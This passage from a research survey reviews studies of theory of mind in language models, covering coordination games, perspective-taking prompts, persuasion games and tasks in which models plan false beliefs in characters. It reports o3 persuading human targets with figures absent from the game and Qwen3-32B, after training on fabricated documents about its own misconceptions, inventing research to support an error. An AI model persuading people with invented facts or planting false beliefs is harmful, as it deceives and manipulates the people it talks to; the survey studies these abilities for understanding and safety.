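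The guesses against humans look sensible. In experiments with people, the most common guesses are around 22 to 33, and if the average is also in that range, the best guess is two thirds of it, or between 15 and 22. The guesses against AI models are less accurate. Kim concentrates on 21 models that guessed lower against AIs, whose guesses in the "other AI models" condition averaged 5.39. Two thirds of that is about 3.6, so in a game between these models, a player who guessed 4 would beat everyone who guessed 0. The models that chose 0 overestimated how many of the others would reason all the way to 0.

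Whether 0 is a good guess depends on which AI models are playing, and the prompt did not include that information. GPT-5's guesses averaged 0.42 in this condition, and GPT-4o's averaged 12.58. A guess of 0 would be nearly justified in a group of GPT-5 instances but not in a mixed group.

Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness, in the functional sense of adjusting one's strategy to opponents who resemble oneself. The main support is that the words "like you" lowered the average guess a little further for 20 of the 21 models. The other model, o1, already guessed 0 every time.

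A simpler explanation is that models stereotype AIs as highly logical. That would account for the large drop between humans and AIs, which averaged 15.6 points across the models' medians. The further drop for "like you" averaged only 1.15 points, although it could not have been large for models already at 0. Kim distinguishes the stereotype from self-modelling in principle, but the criterion for self-awareness does not, because a model can meet it while treating "other AI models" and "AI models like you" identically. o1 meets the criterion, but Gemini 2.0 Flash fails because its median rose by half a point in the "like you" condition, even though it clearly distinguished AIs from humans.

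It is also unclear whether a model that understood itself well would guess lower. Exact copies that reasoned identically would all pick the same number and tie, whatever it was. If the copies' answers varied as much as GPT-4o's did, they would average 11.6, and the best guess would be 7.7 rather than the 11 that GPT-4o typically gave. The phrase "like you" may simply suggest a more advanced AI. Researchers could test this by telling Claude that its opponents are like GPT-5 and checking whether its guesses fall as far.

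### Seeing only what the other has seen

Prompts can also change the viewpoint from which a model answers. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimToM, a method that draws on simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in their position. SimToM uses two separate prompts. Suppose Jim puts a ball in a box, and Avi moves it to a basket while Jim isn't looking. The first prompt asks the model which of these events Jim knows about. The second gives the model only those events and asks where Jim thinks the ball is. Because the second prompt leaves out the move to the basket, the model can answer "the box" without having to ignore the ball's real location.

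The table shows accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions, where random guessing would be right half the time. Models could also fail by declining to answer.

| Model | Direct question | "Reason step by step" | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 24% | 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | 39% | 17% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 34% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 74% | 88% |

These are old models, and the gains depended on the test. GPT-4 already scored 89% on BigToM's false-belief questions when asked directly, and SimToM raised this only to 92%. GPT-3.5 gained 14 points on ToMi's false-belief questions but only 4 on ToMi as a whole, which also includes questions about true beliefs and where things really are, so it must have gained little or nothing on those.

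The two steps needed separate prompts. When Wilf and colleagues put both instructions into a single prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 59% on ToMi's false-belief questions, which is worse than with no instructions. It tended to answer from the real state of the world, presumably because the whole story was still in its context. Using two prompts was not enough by itself. When the first prompt asked for general reasoning instead of a list of what the character knew, the score fell to 32%.

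Wilf and colleagues also had people write the filtered stories, and GPT-3.5 then scored 96%. They conclude that better perspective-taking would nearly solve these benchmarks. That seems right, but in this condition people did the part that requires theory of mind, and GPT-3.5 only had to read a short story and report where the ball was.

The filtering works because the story's narrator knows everything, so the model only has to delete what Jim missed. An agent at work often does not know what its peer has seen. The researchers informally examined 30 questions about real situations, where the first step involves filling in missing information. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly inferred from a passing mention of studying that somebody had not replied to a message because of schoolwork. In others it invented details, and once it based a whole perspective on a premise that was not in the text.

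In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) present Shoes-of-Others, a method designed to work without deleting events. It begins the model's answer with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", using the name of the character in question, and lets the model continue from there. They tested it on two benchmarks, ToMATO and ToMBench, that cover emotions, desires, intentions and knowledge as well as beliefs.

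| Model and benchmark | No added words | Answer begins "Let's think step-by-step" | Answer begins "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ToMATO | 54.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, ToMBench | 49.2% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, ToMATO | 81.4% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, ToMBench | 66.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |

More than half of the smaller model's gain came from reasoning of any kind before answering. The larger model gained only about 2 points overall, but about 4 on second-order questions. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the sentence works by leading the model to produce reasoning that better explains its answer. Their evidence is a correlation that relies on GPT-4o mini to judge which reasoning was more faithful.

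The researchers could not test the original method on OpenAI's models, which do not let users write the start of an answer. When they put the sentence in the prompt instead, it made no real difference to GPT-4o mini's score on ToMATO and lowered its score on ToMBench from 60% to 56%. The exact wording mattered a great deal. "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", without a name, reduced Llama 3 8B's score on ToMATO from 63% to 29%, and a slightly different wording reduced it to 16%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the 16% result probably means the model often failed to give a usable answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily a prompt can disrupt a small model than of why names help.

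### Learning from surprises

Prompting a model once for another's viewpoint does not correct a wrong guess. *Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error* (Leer, Trost and Voruganti, 2023) describes a GPT-4 tutor with an added step for correcting its guesses about what a human student is thinking. The same step could correct one model's guesses about another model.

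Before each message from the student, GPT-4 predicts what the student is thinking and will say next, and lists further information that would help. The system uses that list to search a store of facts about the student, and GPT-4 revises its prediction. When the message arrives, GPT-4 compares it with the prediction, explains what the prediction got wrong, and writes new facts for the store. For example, if GPT-4 predicted that a student would ask for the answer but the student asked for a hint, it might record that this student prefers to work things out alone.

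The company behind the tutor compared this version with an ordinary one in live use. GPT-4 rated 33% of the new version's predictions "wrong", compared with 43% of the ordinary version's. It also rated fewer "very" accurate (11% compared with 15%), so the method seems mainly to have replaced bad guesses with vague but reasonable ones.

The evidence is weak, because GPT-4 graded its own predictions. The new version was also slower, and students sent it about 6 messages per conversation, compared with 12 for the ordinary one, so the two versions predicted different parts of a conversation. The statistical test treated all messages as independent, although many came from the same student. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites the study as showing that metacognitive prompting can improve theory of mind, but one trial of this kind can't establish that. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation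 of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name "metacognitive prompting" for a different method, in which a model interprets a question, answers it provisionally, criticises the answer, confirms it and rates its own confidence.

In these methods a person designs the prompts in advance. The idea of leaving some of that work to the model goes back at least to *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), which proposed "metaprompts", general openings such as "This problem asks us to" that a model completes with details of the task. In *Automated Meta Prompt Engineering for Alignment with the Theory of Mind* (Baughman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), one model drafted articles about the 2024 US Open tennis tournament, which human editors corrected before publication. A second model, the judge, learned to predict those corrections and guided the first by adding feedback to its context.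 The drafts fully met the reviewers' expectations 53.8% of the time, after an average of 4.38 rounds.

The researchers describe this as solving a theory-of-mind problem. The judge may have needed only the patterns in past edits, such as editors cutting repetition, which would make this associative theory of mind. Still, it shows how a model can use prompts to give another model its picture of a third party, right or wrong.

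### Ten agents and a hidden number

Reasoning about others is most useful when agents have to do different things without discussing who does what. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this with a group guessing game. Ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. They cannot communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

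Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 84, and every agent halves the remaining range each time. They might all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9 and 8. Ten 9s make 90, which is too high, and ten 8s make 80, which is too low. If the agents all keep making the same guess, they will never hit the target. They need to guess different numbers, for example six guessing 8 and four guessing 9.

Riedl compared three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt kept the characters and told agents, as a secondary approach, to consider what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

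To find out whether a group was more than a collection of individuals, Riedl measured synergy, which is information that the agents carry together but not separately. One of the measures is

*S* = *I*(*V*<sub>*t*</sub>; *V*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>*k*,*t*</sub>; *V*<sub>*t*+1</sub>).

Here *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is the group's error in round *t*, and *X*<sub>*k*,*t*</sub> is how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another. The formula takes the information the group's current error gives about its next error and subtracts the information each agent's guess, taken alone, gives about that next error.

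Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next error depends only on whether their guesses match. Either guess alone gives no information about the error, but both together determine it, so *S* = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If instead the agents always make the same guess and that guess determines the next error, each guess alone gives the full bit, so *S* = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. The measure is therefore negative when agents duplicate one another.

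Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of the three prompts. Groups showed signs of synergy with all three, including the plain one, so synergy did not require an instruction to think about others. On a related measure for pairs of agents, 37% of groups showed significant synergy with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and only 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt. In one stricter version of that test, only the theory-of-mind groups showed any significant synergy, so the conclusion depends on the statistical method.

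The theory-of-mind prompt had a clearer effect on alignment. With this prompt, the guesses of any three agents helped predict the group's next error, which they did not do with the other two prompts. Agents also differed from one another more consistently in how high they guessed or how they changed their guesses. Riedl concludes that the prompt turns a loose collection of agents into a coordinated group with complementary roles. But the prompt included an instruction to consider roles and complement the group, which agents may have followed without modelling any other agent in particular.

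The coordination also did not make GPT-4.1 groups more successful, since their success rates did not differ significantly between prompts. Riedl found weak signs of an indirect benefit through synergy, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Four other models played the same game with about 100 groups per prompt:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
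| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The three larger models did better with the theory-of-mind prompt than with the plain one, but the personas seem to explain most of this. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction to the personas barely changed Llama 70B's scores, and the other three models scored lower with it. An agent with a cautious engineer persona may round down where one with a bolder persona rounds up, and this is enough to break the deadlock at 8 and 9. The particular mix of personas in a group made no measurable difference.

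Qwen3's reasoning traces show how thinking about others can hinder an agent. Some agents noted that 8 was too low and 9 too high, concluded that the game was contradictory, and repeatedly reread the instructions. Others realised that the other players might have changed their guesses but could not work out how, and kept repeating the same reasoning. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". The agents' reasoning was often correct, because the feedback doesn't reveal what the others did, but they kept reasoning. To make the games run more reliably, Riedl had to add an instruction for Qwen3 to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

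### When two agents think equally far ahead

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* that a common reason theory of mind fails to help agents is that their depths of reasoning aren't compatible. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road may each think carefully about the other, yet both swerve to the same side and crash.

They define depth step by step. An agent of depth 0 treats its partner as part of the surroundings. An agent of depth 1 assumes its partner has depth 0, predicts its action, and chooses the best reply. An agent of depth 2 does the same for a partner of depth 1. In general, in situation *s*, an agent of depth *k* chooses

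*a*<sub>*k*</sub> = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *â*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *a*),

where *â*<sub>*k*−1</sub> is what a partner of depth *k* − 1 would do, *Q* is the total reward the pair can expect, and argmax picks the action *a* that makes *Q* largest.

In their simplest test, two agents built on Llama 3.3 70B choose A or B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points each whenever they choose differently. The game starts with both on the same option, say A, and each agent sees its partner's last move. An agent of depth 0 sees A and switches to B. An agent of depth 1 expects its partner to switch, and so stays on A. An agent of depth 2 expects its partner to stay, and so switches. The scores, out of 75, follow directly:

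| | Partner of depth 0 | Partner of depth 1 | Partner of depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Depth 1 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Depth 2 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

Two agents of depth 1 each wait for the other to move and never score. The same pairs did badly in more realistic tasks. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents share a small kitchen, pairs whose depths differed by one finished a soup in 44 to 51 steps on average. The other pairs took 84 to 100 steps, counting each failure as 100.

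Mu and colleagues conclude that agents need "aligned" depths. In the two-option game, though, depths 0 and 2 lead to exactly the same behaviour, and a pair succeeds whenever one agent stays and the other switches. A rule such as "the first player always stays" would therefore work without any theory of mind, but strangers have no way to agree on such a rule.

Depth also matters less when there are more ways to succeed. In a version with three options, pairs that had scored 0 earned 41 to 66 points, while pairs of depth-1 and depth-2 agents sometimes earned as few as 47. The researchers also made the models' choices more random in this version, which may explain part of the change.

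Their solution is an adaptive agent that estimates how deeply its partner reasons. It predicts the partner's next move at depths 0, 1 and 2, and keeps a weight for each depth. Each wrong prediction multiplies that depth's weight by *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.37. If depths 0 and 2 have both been wrong twice and depth 1 never, the weights are 0.14, 1 and 0.14, so the agent relies on the depth 1 prediction about 79% of the time. With partners of fixed depth, it scored 70 to 73 points out of 75.

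A variant that always uses the most accurate prediction so far did slightly better with fixed partners, but two such agents playing each other scored 0 because they adapted in the same way at the same time. Two agents that chose at random according to the weights scored 68, because chance eventually made them differ. Much like Riedl's personas, the randomness helped by breaking a symmetry, without giving either agent a better understanding of the other.

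### Better predictions or just more thinking?

The newest direct comparison of these methods is in *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), which tested them in Overcooked with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. During play, the agents also answered questions about their partners, including what the partner would do next and what the partner thought the agent was trying to do (a second-order belief). Each question had six options, so guessing would score 17%.

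| Method | Game score | Partner's belief | Partner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 94.7 | 42% | 55% |
| Theory-of-mind prompt | 96.4 | 40% | 56% |
| SimToM | 96.7 | 44% | 58% |
| Adaptive theory of mind | 98.9 | 46% | 60% |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 98.7 | 44% | 58% |
| ToM2Vec (requires training) | 106.7 | 52% | 64% |
| Partner's actual thoughts provided | 117.7 | not tested | not tested |

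The theory-of-mind prompt barely changed the agents' results or their knowledge of their partners. Adaptive theory of mind did better, but it scored almost the same as an agent that reasoned three times and took the majority decision, without paying special attention to its partner. With 300 questions of each kind, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. At least for this model, most of the prompts' benefit could have come from more reasoning.

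Giving the model its partner's actual intention and next action raised the score by 23 points, but asking the model to form a better picture of its partner did not produce one. (Experiments on persuasion also compare giving a model its target's beliefs with making it find them out.) The researchers propose training the model instead. Before it reasons, the model produces ten vectors, which training pushes towards vectors taken from the partner's own reasoning. This recovered about half of the possible gain. Training a model to describe its partner's reasoning in words helped much less, perhaps because a sentence tends to commit the model to one guess when several are plausible.

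Prompts did somewhat better in a few other games. A theory-of-mind prompt raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 62% to 68%, and SimToM raised the average score in Hanabi from 8.9 to 10.3 out of 25. The negotiation result comes from 100 games per method, too few to rule out chance.

A prompt can also improve a model's play without improving its predictions. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) measured the two separately. Compared with a simple question-and-answer prompt, step-by-step reasoning consistently helped models adapt to a partner but had mixed effects on how well they predicted it. Models adapted slightly less well with more elaborate prompts than with step-by-step reasoning. Such prompts may help stronger models more, as they helped Gemini 3.1 Pro in the word game when neither player knew the other's profession. Nobody seems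 to have repeated the kitchen comparison with a frontier model as the prompted agent.

### Texts that state what a model believes

The most direct way to change a model's picture of a peer is to tell it what the peer believes. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports an unusual version of this, in which the model reads texts about itself. The experiment tested whether Qwen3-32B answers questions by predicting what a character called Qwen would say. If it does, convincing the model that Qwen holds a false belief should make it state that belief when it speaks as Qwen.

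Researchers generated about 20,000 documents claiming that Qwen has a specific misconception. One set claimed that Qwen wrongly believes a certain enzyme complex can work without lipoic acid. The documents also gave the correct answer. After training Qwen3-32B on them, the researchers asked it about Qwen's errors and about the chemistry itself. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In it, they told the model that it was Qwen or that it was Claude, asked it to role-play Qwen, or said nothing.

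The trained model attributed the misconception to Qwen under every system prompt. When told that it was Claude, it generally answered the chemistry questions correctly, so it could attribute a false belief to another model without adopting it. When told that it was Qwen, it stated the falsehood more often, and most often when asked to role-play Qwen. In one example, it invented recent research to support the error.

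The effect was much weaker when the false belief could harm a user, such as one about when a toxic nickel compound forms. It also varied from one harmless fact to another, and it took far more training to appear when the model reasoned before answering. A model that only predicted its character would treat harmful and harmless errors the same way, unless it also predicted that the character would avoid harmful ones. The researchers call the result negative overall and think that Qwen3-32B is mostly well described as just being Qwen.

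They also warn that the model may have read "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to role-play. To test this, they suggest training the model to identify as a particular character without a system prompt, then repeating the questions.

When the researchers put a sample of the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the model adopted none of the false beliefs. It still accepted that Qwen held them, although the documents were fabricated and Qwen's own answers to the chemistry questions showed that it did not. A prompt can evidently mislead a model about another model's beliefs without changing what the first model believes about the world.

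## Planning actions and messages that change another agent's beliefs

A model can predict where Sally will look for her marble by working forwards from the story to the most likely next step. To make her look in the box, it has to start from that outcome and search for an action that would cause it. Ho and colleagues argue that planning is usually harder than prediction because people mostly plan to cause things that would otherwise be unlikely. A planner has to imagine the effects of many possible actions and remember the promising ones long enough to compare them, whereas a forecaster can stop after finding the most likely outcome.

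Familiar patterns also help less with planning. To change what Sally does, a planner has to apply in reverse the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, and work out that showing her the marble in the box would give her a new belief. Success at planning theory of mind is therefore better evidence of a causal understanding of minds than a correct answer to a question.

Two studies from 2026 gave language models such tasks and got results that seem to conflict. OpenAI's o3 had to persuade a simple program to choose a policy, and it did no better than chance unless the researchers told o3 what information and preferences the program had. GPT-5 had to move people and objects between rooms until the people held particular beliefs, and it did better than human participants.

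### Two facts to disclose and two to withhold

In the game that Moore and colleagues used, a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, A, B and C. One scenario is about AI policy, and each proposal in it may increase, decrease or leave unchanged the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose A, but the target knows only five and starts out preferring C.

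The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and it chooses the proposal with the best total. In the researchers' example, it likes all three. The four facts it lacks are that A would speed up development, that C would reduce safety, and that B would both speed up development and increase public trust. Suppose a proposal gains a point for each increase in something the target likes and loses a point for each decrease. If A starts at 0, the rules of the game fix all the other scores:

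| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (tie) |
| C reduces safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | C (tie) |
| Both of these facts | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

If proposals tie, the target stays with the one it preferred first, so neither praising A nor criticising C is enough on its own. Telling the target everything also fails, because it learns how good B is. The persuader has to disclose two particular facts and withhold two others, and the right choice depends on what the target knows and values. If the target disliked fast development, for example, the fact about A's speed would make A less appealing.

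In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target values and already knows, so one well-chosen message can persuade it. In the hidden condition, the persuader sees neither and has to learn both by asking.

The target in the first experiment was a program that Moore and colleagues call the rational bot. It truthfully answers questions about what it knows and likes but never volunteers anything. It believes every fact the persuader discloses about the proposals and ignores all other arguments. GPT-4o classifies the persuader's messages as questions or disclosures, but a fixed rule determines the bot's choice.

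### o3 against the rational bot

The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal in this experiment and in two later ones with human targets.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
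| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

With three proposals, it might seem that chance would be one in three. But the target starts with a different preference, and two of the nine facts ruin the persuader's case. Moore and colleagues calculated how often a persuader would win by disclosing *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed:

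P(win) = (7/9)<sup>*n*</sup> [1 − 2(6/7)<sup>*n*</sup> + (5/7)<sup>*n*</sup>].

The first factor is the probability of never disclosing either of the two harmful facts. The part in brackets is the probability of disclosing both necessary facts when every disclosure comes from the remaining seven. The product is highest for six disclosures, at 0.22 × 0.34, or about 7.5%. The researchers rounded this up to a more generous 10% for this experiment.

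In hidden games, o3 made 5.3 disclosures on average and won 6% of the time, close to the 7.4% that the formula gives for five random disclosures. People made only 2.5 disclosures on average but won 29% of games. Two or three random disclosures would win between 2% and 5%, so people must have chosen their facts well. The researchers acknowledge that beating random disclosure does not rule out strategies simpler than reasoning about the bot's mind.

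One hidden game shows how o3 went wrong. It opened by claiming that A would speed up development and increase public trust, that B would slow development, and that C would damage trust. It repeated much the same case twice before asking, in its fourth message, whether the bot valued speed and trust. The bot disliked both. o3 then claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, but the game doesn't assign sizes to effects, and the bot ignored the claim. By contrast, a successful human persuader in another scenario began by asking what the bot was choosing and what it liked and disliked. That person's first argument mistakenly praised A for something the bot disliked, but the second one worked.

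o3 asked 4.7 questions per hidden game, compared with 6.1 for people. It tended to disclose facts before establishing whether they would help, and a persuader cannot take back a disclosed fact. Once it had the information, it usually used it well, as its 65% in the revealed condition shows.

### Does o3 lack the ability or fail to use it?

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 has only an associative theory of mind, while people also have a causal one. But a persuader must track up to 17 pieces of information, so limits on planning or memory could also explain o3's performance.

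The bot also differs from most human partners, who usually offer relevant information without being asked. A model trained on human conversations may act as if the bot will do the same. This can't fully explain o3's poor performance, because human persuaders faced the same bot. When a message contained no question or disclosure, the bot's standard reply also said that it would answer questions about what it knew or liked.

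Classifier errors might also explain the poor results. When a person checked 74 messages, GPT-4o, the classifier, had missed 8 of 34 disclosures and 3 of 17 questions. But GPT-4o also classified o3's messages in the revealed condition, where o3 won most games.

The game's first version provides better evidence. According to *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI, won 78% of revealed games but was not reliably better than chance when the bot's mental states were hidden. The four other models in that study did about as badly in hidden games, so the failure is not unique to o3. Adding an example of a well-played game to the prompt raised o1-preview's win rate in hidden games to 60%, and making it choose explicitly between asking and disclosing at every turn raised it to 80%. Each of these results comes from only 20 games,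 but the increases are large. Hinting that it might want to ask about preferences did not help.

It seems o1-preview could plan around a target's beliefs and desires once the task made it find them out first. This was not enough for GPT-4o and two Llama models, which also asked more questions in the altered games, in some cases every time, but did not win more often.

Whether failing to ask questions counts as a failure of theory of mind depends partly on how the term is defined. The researchers argue that it does count, because good questions require some idea of what there is to learn about another mind. That is reasonable, but a model that fails to ask may still be able to reason about beliefs and desires as causes. Given the results with altered games, I doubt that o3's 6% shows an inability to reason this way.

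The human scores also call for caution. People did no better when they could see the bot's values and knowledge (the revealed condition), and they still asked 3.4 questions per game about them. Individual results ranged from winning every game to winning none. The researchers suspect that many participants had trouble reading and understanding the instructions. o3's lead in the revealed condition may reflect its ability to keep track of 17 items more than its understanding of minds.

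### Winning people over without asking

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the bot with human targets, assigned each a set of values, and paid them a bonus for choosing according to those values. o3 now won 51% of hidden games, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Human persuaders won 34%, and the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), but o3's lead in the revealed condition was clear.

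Moore and colleagues then worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the hidden condition, both o3 and the human persuaders would have persuaded it in 2% of games, so neither was winning through the careful selection of facts that the first experiment required. People evidently can plan using a model of another mind when they have to, but they seem not to when the other person is easier to convince.

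People and the bot differ partly because they handle ties differently. The bot always keeps its first preference, but a person may switch as a courtesy when the persuader's proposal looks just as good. Human targets chose as the bot would have in 61% of games, made a different but equally good choice in 20%, and made a better choice in 19%. They hardly ever chose worse, so o3 did not generally succeed by persuading people to act against their own interests.

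But it did use arguments that the bot would have ignored. In one game about school lunches, the target preferred a proposal that would give students more choice. o3 replied that too much choice leads children to throw food away and gave figures for how much, although the game contained no information about waste. The target wavered and eventually agreed to o3's proposal.

The researchers also suggest that o3 may have persuaded people through the volume of what it said, since it disclosed far more facts than human persuaders did. Their supplementary analysis gives this little support. In the second experiment, longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for who was persuading, and the number of facts disclosed made no clear difference.

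In the third experiment, targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Persuaders could now also try to change what targets cared about. When the survey answers were hidden, o3 persuaded 43% of targets, which was not clearly more than the 37% persuaded by humans. When persuaders could see the answers, o3 persuaded 94% and humans persuaded 54%.

That 94% is 17 games out of 18. The researchers had planned to exclude any game in which the target's first choice did not fit their values, which removed about half of the completed games with human persuaders and three quarters of those with o3. When the researchers put these games back in, o3 still beat human persuaders in the revealed condition and also beat them in the hidden one, but its results in the two conditions no longer clearly differed. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but it is fairly safe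 to conclude that o3 could persuade people at least as well as other people could. It did so while asking them very little, so a model's success at persuasion is poor evidence that it understands the person it is persuading.

### Moving a laptop and its witness

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) removes conversation from the task. It adapts ExploreToM, the program that generates stories and tracks what each character believes. The model receives a list of goals and has to create events that fulfil them, instead of reading a story and answering questions. It can move characters into or out of a room, move objects to another room, put them in containers or take them out, and change properties such as a laptop's charge.

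Characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they observe. They notice everything that happens in the room they are in, but cannot see inside closed containers. One set of goals reads: Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in the reception. Three steps are enough:

| Step | Where the laptop is | Where Olivia is | Where Olivia thinks the laptop is |
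|---|---|---|---|
| Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room | break room | break room | break room |
| Move Olivia to the cafeteria | break room | cafeteria | break room |
| Move the laptop to the reception | reception | cafeteria | break room |

The order of actions matters because Olivia will see the laptop go if the model moves it before she leaves. The model also cannot put everything straight in its final place, because Olivia has to visit a room that neither she nor the laptop will end up in. The model is in the building too, and must be in the same room as an object to move it.

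Second-order goals require more witnesses. For example, if the goal is for Liam to know that Olivia is mistaken about where the laptop is, he could be in the break room with her and the laptop, see her leave, and stay to watch someone take the laptop away.

The researchers wrote 24 basic goals covering true beliefs, false beliefs and four second-order combinations, such as a true belief about someone's false belief. Each kind of belief can be about the room an object is in, the room a person is in, the container an object is in, or an object's properties. They then combined basic goals into 64 pairs and 32 triples, bringing the total to 120 goals. They set each goal in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, which gave 600 tasks. Of these, 440 involved at least one false belief.

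Forty people who had passed two simple practice tasks also attempted 15 tasks each, which gave one human attempt per task. People had done unexpectedly badly with a text version in a pilot, so the researchers gave the 40 participants a picture of the rooms with people and objects they could drag around.

For comparison, models also took a question-and-answer version of every task. The researchers generated a story in which the goals were achieved and asked about each belief and location. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly.

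| | Creating true beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Answering about false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks overall. Its advantage over people came entirely from tasks involving false beliefs. People might do better with practice, since each had only one try at each task in an unfamiliar interface. GPT-5's success varied more from setting to setting than people's did, even though moving from a hospital to a hotel, for example, changes only the names. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words and less on a single general ability.

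### Why false beliefs are harder to create

Everyone found it harder to create false beliefs than true ones. In both cases the model has to make sure that Olivia sees something, but to give her a false belief it also has to make sure that she doesn't see what happens next.

Slater and colleagues argue that true-belief goals still require theory of mind, because the right characters have to witness the right events. But the two Haiku models, which are older and smaller, matched GPT-5 on true beliefs and almost never created a false one, which suggests that true-belief goals require very little theory of mind. All the characters and objects start in the same room, so a model that keeps everybody together while it rearranges things will often give them true beliefs without considering what they know. The researchers think it is good for safety that false beliefs are harder to create, but the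 gap between the true-belief and false-belief results may just reflect how easy the true-belief tasks were, and for GPT-5 it was only 8 points.

Tasks with more goals were also harder, as expected when all the goals must be true at once. GPT-5 completed 60% to 70% of false-belief tasks with three, four or five basic goals. For people and the newer models, second-order beliefs were no harder than first-order ones.

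### Doing what one cannot describe

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse at acting than at answering questions. Their answers partly predicted whether they could carry out a task. Sonnet failed to carry out 69% of the false-belief tasks whose questions it also failed, compared with 52% of all false-belief tasks.

GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, but often on different tasks. It failed the questions for 102 of the 440 tasks, but still created the required beliefs in 74 of these. It failed when acting only slightly more often on tasks where it had failed the questions (27% compared with 20%). A test with only questions would have missed some of what GPT-5 could do. Slater and colleagues suggest that its training as an agent may have made it better at tasks that require acting. It may also be that an agent can choose a simple way to reach its goal,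 while a reader has to follow whatever happens in the story.

It is unclear how much this shows about understanding minds. In this world, a character's belief about an object is the last thing that character saw, and the characters have no desires. The rule that is enough to predict Sally's behaviour therefore covers most of the psychology in these tasks. GPT-5 did more than predict, since it had to use the rule backwards and plan several steps to control what each character saw last. But it did not have to combine beliefs with desires, as o3 did, or deal with a character who refused to leave the room.

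### Working a belief out and finding it out

The results for GPT-5 and o3 are easier to reconcile given where each model got its information. GPT-5 could work out every belief from the rules and its own actions. o3 could do nearly the same in the revealed condition, where the prompt included the target bot's values and knowledge, and it also beat people there. In the hidden condition, o3 could not work out the bot's preferences by reasoning alone. It had to identify the missing information, ask for it, and hold back its arguments until it had the answer.

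This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models. GPT-5 came out four months after o3 and might have done better in the hidden game. Nobody seems to have tested one model on both tasks.

A test of GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, suggests the same. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had it play many rounds of hide-and-seek against algorithms designed to predict its moves. In each round, both players choose one of two actions. The seeker wins if the choices match, and otherwise the hider wins. The researchers could calculate exactly what each algorithm predicted GPT-5.4 would do.

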